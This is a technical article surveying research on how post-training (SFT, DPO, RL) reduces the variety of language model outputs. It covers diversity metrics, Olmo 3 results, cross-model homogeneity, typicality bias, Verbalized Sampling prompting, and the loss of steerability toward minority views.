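The six RL-Zero versions were trained with rewards directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO. The rewards were for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a general mixture of tasks.

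Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. The temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.95. The researchers removed the written reasoning before measuring, so their results apply only to the final answers.

### Four measures of variety

The first measure is of variety in wording. It counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the 16 answers and divides by the number expected if the tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary. The division keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they repeat common sequences.

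The second concerns meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector *e*, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the *K* answers:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The third, the Vendi score, converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

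Here the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by *K*. They show how the answers spread over independent directions, and the formula uses them in place of the probabilities in an entropy. Suppose eight of the 16 answers are copies of one text, the other eight are copies of another, and the two texts have a similarity of zero. Then 64 of the 120 pairs differ, so *D* is 0.53, and the Vendi score is exactly 2.

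The fourth measure uses a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. Kirk and colleagues had used all these measures except the Vendi score.

### Where the variety went

The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks. All figures are percentages of the base model's score.

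| Line | SFT | DPO | Rewards | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Almost all of the loss of variety in Think came from training on examples to imitate, while in Instruct, DPO also caused a large share of it. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models, so 16 answers effectively contained fewer than two different ones.

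The Instruct line began with the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38 per cent of the base model's variety left. Instruct's own fine-tuning raised that to 62 per cent, so the 38 per cent loss in the Instruct row reflects a partial recovery from a larger loss. DPO then removed 23 of Instruct's 62 points, more than a third, but only 4 of Think's 38. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left to lose.

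They attribute Think's early loss to its two teachers. This is plausible, since a model that imitates a narrow set of answers should give less varied answers itself. But the two lines' data also differ in format and subject matter, and nobody trained Olmo on the same prompts with more teachers. Both lines also finished with nearly the same variety, so broader data delayed the loss in Instruct but didn't prevent it.

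The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also learned much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. In story writing, which their training did not reward, they kept all of the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Stories from the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons, but the Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

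Where reward training alone improved the answers, variety sometimes fell sharply. The version with general rewards won 77 per cent of comparisons with the base model on one set of open-ended instructions, but its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.319 to 0.155. A version with longer training on programming solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, far more than the base model. Its correct programs were less varied than Instruct's, at 0.071 against 0.091. Variety can also fall when answers don't improve. The version rewarded for following instructions lost nearly as much variety on the same open-ended instructions, and its answers got worse.

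Reward training could also reduce variety in a model that had already been through the other stages. On school mathematics, DPO restored 21 points of Instruct's variety, and reward training then removed 37.

These results all come from one family of models at one size and one temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, which the base model's developers recommend, its answers scored an average of 0.368 for variety in meaning instead of 0.323, so it had slightly more variety to lose than the table shows. Karouzos and colleagues checked this only for the base model, and a different temperature for the trained models could still change the size of the gaps.

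### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right ones

As with the fall in entropy, part of this loss may only reflect fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety in meaning twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 answers and then over the correct ones. If the loss is just as large among correct answers, removing mistakes cannot explain it. The last column divides the loss among correct answers by the loss among all answers:

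| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Simple programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
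| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety had been among programs that did not work. On instructions with checkable rules, such as a word limit, nearly all of it had been among acceptable answers. The paper's summary gives similar figures for most tasks. It puts the share of the loss that came from correct answers at 83 per cent for instructions, 57 to 64 for mathematics and under 10 for HumanEval. For MBPP it gives 38 per cent, well below what the paper's tabulated scores imply. The split is also approximate, because variety among correct answers is measured only on prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model's correct answers therefore come from fewer and probably easier problems.

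The narrowing among correct answers makes voting less effective. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, means drawing several answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 answers, it raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56 to 80 per cent, but Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4. Think had less room to improve, but a fairer comparison gives a similar result. On algebra, RL-Zero and a version of Think that skipped its reasoning both solved about 49 per cent of problems in one attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for this version of Think.

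### New words for the same idea

Variety in wording often survived training or grew. For stories, Think's wording score rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording score may be because the base model repeated itself within stories, which lowers the score even if the stories differ from one another. In school mathematics, variety in wording fell too, from 0.45 to 0.32.

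On questions about contested values, Think lost 78 per cent of its variety in meaning, but its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Its contradiction score was 1.04, compared with 0.95 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from different viewpoints or from incoherence. They could see from their vectors that the answers had moved closer together, but not which opinions had disappeared.

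### Suppressing the written reasoning

Think might give uniform answers because it always reasons in the same style first. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the three Think models answer immediately. On most tasks, this did not restore variety. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school mathematics and by 32 on geometry and HumanEval. They conclude that the loss lies in the weights and does not depend on the format of the answer.

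They describe this as no recovery on any task, but summaries did become more varied. For Reddit posts, the finished Think model's variety in meaning doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The share of its summaries that a judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38 to 13 per cent. News summaries also became more varied and worse. The extra variety may therefore be mostly bad summaries, though the researchers did not separate good from bad ones here. The test also removes only one of the model's habits, and provides little evidence about prompts that ask for different answers.

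### The same data with different methods

The Olmo comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because both change from stage to stage. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) controlled the data in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. They trained models to prefer one side, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

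All three methods made the models increasingly favor the preferred side, even on topics left out of training. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. They also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further fine-tuning on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default preference.

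Training on one-sided data can thus narrow a model, whether the method uses imitation, preference pairs or rewards. The examples in this experiment almost always favoured the same side, so it does not show how much each method would narrow a model trained on mixed data.

### Sameness across companies

Models from different companies also resemble one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the rivers and weavers example in the first section, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. For 100 of the requests, they drew 50 answers from each model at temperature 1.0. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

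The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These similarities look less extreme when compared with a better baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request are more alike because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from the original study that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, around the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

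Models still repeat ideas more than the shared request alone would explain, though the effect is smaller. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs from the same model did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The overlap between companies is harder to judge. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers, which came from about 8 of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number of models would be 1 if every model had its own separate style and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

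Neither study shows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares ten open models with people on two narrower tasks, choosing colours that go with a word and judging which concepts are most alike. No model varied as much as people on colours, and only a few models without preference training did on concepts. Versions with preference training were mostly no more varied than their counterparts without it.

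Jiang and colleagues could not determine why different companies' models resemble one another, but they suggest shared data and training on other models' text as possible causes. Olmo 3 Think, for example, was trained on answers from an Alibaba model and a DeepSeek model, and Olmo 3 Instruct was trained partly on answers from OpenAI models. If many developers fine-tune on answers from the same few models, their own models could acquire the same habits before any reward training begins.

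## Whether prompting can bring the lost variety back

A model that tells nearly everyone the same joke may still be able to write others. Removing the written reasoning from Olmo 3 Think did not restore its variety on most tasks, but the model was not asked for several different answers in that test. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for several different answers and recovered much of the variety. Dierking and colleagues instead told their trained models which view to take, and found that the models often could not take it.

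### Raters who prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues trace the lost variety to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. The researchers call this typicality bias and write it as an extra term in the reward:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

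Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, the log-probability under the base model is a proxy for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 when the probabilities came from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when they came from another base model, GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47.

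If one of two equally correct answers is clumsy or confusing, a base model would probably give it a lower probability. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a sensible preference for clear writing. Zhang and colleagues found that base models favoured the winning answer in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs from four other datasets, but they could not control for correctness in those datasets, and GPT-4 had labelled one of them.

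### How the bias sharpens the distribution

The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(*R*/β). The bias contributes the factor exp(α log π_ref/β), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. Together with the reference probability already in the formula, this gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big)$$

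Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Without the bias, the optimum keeps these proportions at every β. With an α of 0.5, it becomes more concentrated as β falls:

| | Exponent | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| β = 0.5 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| β = 0.1 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.21 |
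| β = 0.05 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |

The effect is like lowering the temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens. GX-Chen and colleagues show that small reward gaps can make one answer dominate, but they don't predict which one. If raters like typical text, the answer that was already most common will usually win.

However, the measured weights of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers are *T* tokens long, the exponent should be 1 + α/(*T*β). With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is only 1.06 for 100-token answers, compared with 6.7 if length is ignored. The sharpening would still be strong for short answers under a weak penalty. For 20-token jokes and a β of 0.02, the exponent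 is 2.4.

Raters' preferences also cannot explain most of the loss in the one case the researchers followed through training. They measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, as the average difference in meaning between poems. The score was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. About 70 per cent of the loss therefore occurred before the model trained on any preference pairs. A taste for typical text also does not explain the increased use of words such as "nuanced", which Llama's Instruct version used far more than its base model did.

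### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In Verbalized Sampling, the user prompts the model for five answers and a probability for each. The prompt includes an instruction to sample at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each answer should have a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit generally makes the answers more varied, so the user can adjust the variety without access to the logits.

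The prompt is based on the idea that even a completely collapsed model's most likely reply depends on the request. The model answers "Tell me a joke about coffee" with one particular joke, but it answers a request for five jokes with probabilities with a list, which can contain different jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. Their proof assumes that the list contains the right probabilities, so experiments have to test whether real models write such lists.

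The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers to each prompt by asking for five at a time. The answers varied 1.6 to 2.1 times as much in meaning as when they asked for one at a time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller versions. Quality, as graded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changed little on average, but the story score of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43.8 to 37.8.

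Much of this gain might come from asking for a list at all, so the useful comparison is with a list that has no probabilities:

| Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
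| Share of known answers found in 100 attempts | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Die rolls, KL divergence from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

For jokes, factual questions and dice, the plain list accounted for nearly all of the improvement, because a model writing its fifth joke, for example, has the first four in its context and can avoid repeating them. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

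An independent test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with an existing prompt that asked for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the simpler prompt covered 92.8 per cent of the known answers for GPT-4o and 92.4 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Verbalized Sampling covered 77.6 and 89.3 per cent. Part of the difference came from the placement of the request for probabilities. Moving it from the system prompt to the user's message raised Verbalized Sampling's coverage to 87.2 and 93.8 per cent. The test used questions whose answers can be listed, so it does not contradict the gains for poems and stories.

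In the method's best-known result, Tulu 3's poems after DPO had 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety. Asking for one poem at a time kept only 23.8 per cent, so the method restored a little over half of the variety that training had removed. Some of the base model's variety may have come from bad poems, which would not be worth recovering.

The extra variety helped in at least one use. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompt, then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on solutions to them. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8 per cent on three mathematics tests. Their average rose to 36.1 per cent with problems from Verbalized Sampling and 34.3 per cent with problems from plain lists, but fell to 30.6 per cent with problems written one at a time.

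### Stated probabilities and sampled answers

Zhang and colleagues checked the probabilities themselves by asking Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with a probability for each. They averaged the probabilities over ten replies and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that weights all 50 states equally. Asking for one state at a time, 500 times, mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

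The close match is only between web text and the probabilities that the models wrote down. A person could also guess that web pages mention California more often than Wyoming. In a larger test with 40 questions, the researchers counted the models' actual answers. The average divergence from the web text was 3.50 with Verbalized Sampling, which was lower than 4.27 for plain lists and 14.43 for single answers, but much higher than the divergence for the stated probabilities of the states.

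A stated probability does not come from the logits of the answer beside it. The "0.10" after a joke is itself a short string of tokens, which the model draws like any other text. Several studies have found large gaps between the two kinds of probability:

- In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination at temperature 0.2 all returned the same airport, Chicago O'Hare. At the same temperature, a stated distribution covered 35 airports, with an entropy equivalent to about 16 equally likely choices. The low temperature explains part of the gap, but separate requests gave very concentrated answers at 1.0 too.
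- *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A model can repeat that figure correctly while its own probabilities for "heads" and "tails" are far from it.
- *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from given distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the models failed every statistical test. They did better within one list, where each number could depend on the earlier ones.
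- *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found similar failures, including in Olmo 3. When models chose at random from a set of moves, their favourites depended on the order in which the prompt listed the moves.

The distribution a model states is generally not the one from which it draws a single answer, but it may be more useful. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people's answers in psychology experiments. On text tasks, the median divergence from the human distribution was 0.11 for stated distributions and 0.29 for ten repeated answers. The second figure is probably higher partly because ten answers give only a rough distribution. *CogGym* also stresses that the two quantities are different, since a stated distribution predicts people's answers and repeated answers show how much the model itself varies.

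A program can ask the model for a list of answers and pick one with a random number generator. This avoids the model's poor sampling, but the answers can only be as varied as the list. If the model lists the same five jokes every time, every user will get one of those five.

### When a model cannot take the other side

Some users want a particular view that differs from the model's usual one. Dierking and colleagues distinguish two effects training can have on such a view. In default collapse, the model rarely gives the view when the prompt does not mention it. In steerability loss, the model fails to give it even when the prompt asks for it. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default does little harm if it switches for a user who says they are vegan, but it is of little use to that user if it cannot switch.

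The 2,953 questions in their experiments cover the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural values. One dimension runs from individualism to collectivism, and another from tolerance of uncertainty to a wish for structure. A typical question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. For each model and training setting, they trained twelve copies, one towards each end of each dimension.

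The researchers measured both kinds of loss from the first token of the reply. The prompt labelled the two answers A and B, and they recorded the probability of each letter. They then swapped the labels, measured again and averaged the two probabilities for each answer. Suppose the trained side gets 0.60 and the other side 0.30 when the trained side is labelled A, and they get 0.35 and 0.50 after the swap. The averages are 0.475 and 0.40, so the model gives the trained side more probability overall, even though A is the more probable letter in both orders.

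With a neutral prompt, the share of questions on which the trained side wins measures default collapse. For steerability, the prompt tells the model to follow one side and then, separately, the other. A question counts only if the requested side wins both times. A recognition test works in the same way, but asks which answer matches a described principle instead of asking the model to follow it. Llama 3.1 gave these results on questions left out of training:

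| | Trained side wins by default | Follows both sides when asked | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

These percentages show only which answer is more probable, not how large the gap is. A model that gives the trained side 51 per cent on every question has the same default score as one that gives it 99 per cent, although its sampled answers would be far more varied. Some of the trained models also put very little probability on either letter, so their scores compared two tiny probabilities. Those low probabilities don't explain the loss of steerability, which was just as severe in the six fine-tuned Llama models that kept at least 80 per cent of their probability on the letters.

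### How the method and strength of training matter

With RLHF on Llama 3.1, the trained side won by default on 52 per cent of questions at a β of 0.2, 69 per cent at 0.05 and 90 per cent at 0.02. The model's ability to follow and recognise both sides declined during training at every β, and faster when β was small. With only two possible answers, the researchers could compute the average reward and the penalty exactly instead of sampling, so sampling noise cannot have caused this collapse.

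DPO on GPT-4.1 mini separated the two kinds of loss more clearly. The model's default answers became almost completely one-sided at every penalty strength β. With a β of 2, it could still take either side when prompted on more than 80 per cent of questions, compared with fewer than 25 per cent at 0.05. A strong penalty can therefore leave a model with a one-sided default that a prompt can override.

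In another set of RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preference on a quarter of the training questions. At a β of 0.001, the trained side still won by default on 93 per cent of questions, about the same as with unanimous preferences. The reward model had learned the majority preference and applied it to nearly every question, including those where the preference had been reversed. With 45 per cent of the preferences reversed, the trained side won by default on 70 per cent of questions.

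The models kept more of their ability to take a requested side when they answered in their own words. A judge model scored each free-text answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant it fully took the requested side and 4 meant it was balanced. When asked for the side that training opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before fine-tuning and 5.12 afterwards. It still argued for that side on average, although it almost never chose it in the multiple-choice test. With RLHF, free-text steerability depended more on how long training lasted than on β, and the runs with the strongest penalties were among the least steerable.

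### Restoring recognition

When a model failed to follow a side, it usually also failed to recognise it. Training the fine-tuned Llama models only to recognise sides reversed both failures, as the table shows. In free text, the retrained models scored 6.63 for following instructions, slightly better than before any training, although some of the twelve now often gave unusable answers.

The recovery suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the models needed to represent the other side. It is weaker evidence that poor recognition caused the problem, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may help with the other.

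A second experiment also suggests that a model's ability to follow a group's views is only loosely linked to its ability to recognise that group's answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on political survey questions, towards the majority answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Its ability to follow both groups fell from 46 to 31 per cent, while its recognition of their answers rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Training on recognition then raised both scores to about 65 per cent.

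### Training towards a mix of views

Recognition training mostly leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target distribution *q* over views, such as half for each side, and adding a second penalty to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

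Here $p_\pi$ gives the share of the model's answers that express each view, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. If $p_0$ is the mix of views in the optimum without this penalty, the new optimum has the mix

$$p^*(s) \propto p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

Suppose ordinary training would give one side 99 per cent of the answers and the target is an even split. If λ equals β, the other side's share rises from 1 to 9 per cent, and if λ is nine times β, it rises to 39 per cent.

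The new penalty also removes the extreme sensitivity to small reward gaps. With an even target, a λ of 1 and a gap of 0.1 between the best answers on each side, the better side's share approaches 52.5 per cent as β goes to zero, compared with 100 per cent without the penalty. But the new penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers within each side, so the model may still express each view in a single way.

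The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a judge model to place each sampled answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. The program keeps a record of recent scores and adds λ(log *q* − log *p*) to each answer's reward, where *q* is the target share of answers with that score and *p* is the recent share. Suppose λ is 1 and a score should make up 25 per cent of answers. If it has recently made up only 5 per cent, an answer with that score gets a bonus of 1.6. If it has made up 50 per cent, the answer's reward is reduced by 0.7.

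The running record combines answers to many prompts, so the goal is easier to meet than the one in the formula. A model could meet it by always giving the individualist answer to half of the questions and the collectivist answer to the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider this a natural goal for a deployed assistant, but meeting it would not prevent mode collapse on any single question.

In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix for another. In the first, the average probability of the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 per cent, while the KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82 to 91 per cent and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The judge that measured these mixes was also used in training. They did not test whether the method keeps a model steerable.

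### When a prompt is likely to be enough

Verbalized Sampling should work best with large models and questions that have many familiar answers, when a person can use the whole list of answers or a program can choose from it. Smaller models gain less, and the method may make their writing worse. It is also a poor choice when the answers to separate requests must follow exact probabilities, as in a simulated lottery.

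The failures that Dierking and colleagues found should be most likely after long training with a weak penalty on data that almost always favour the same side. Their training questions also had the same multiple-choice form as the test on which the models did worst. The data used to train a general assistant cover many subjects and seldom favour one side so consistently, which may be why the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests could still produce other jokes and stories. On a narrow matter such as tone, though, raters or the developer's rules may favour one side nearly every time.

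Neither group tried Verbalized Sampling on a model with one-sided training. Such a model might list five versions of the trained view, since nothing in the prompt mentions the other one. A prompt that names the missing view would be a better test. The model should preferably answer in free text, because the loss looked much larger in the multiple-choice results than in the models' own words.
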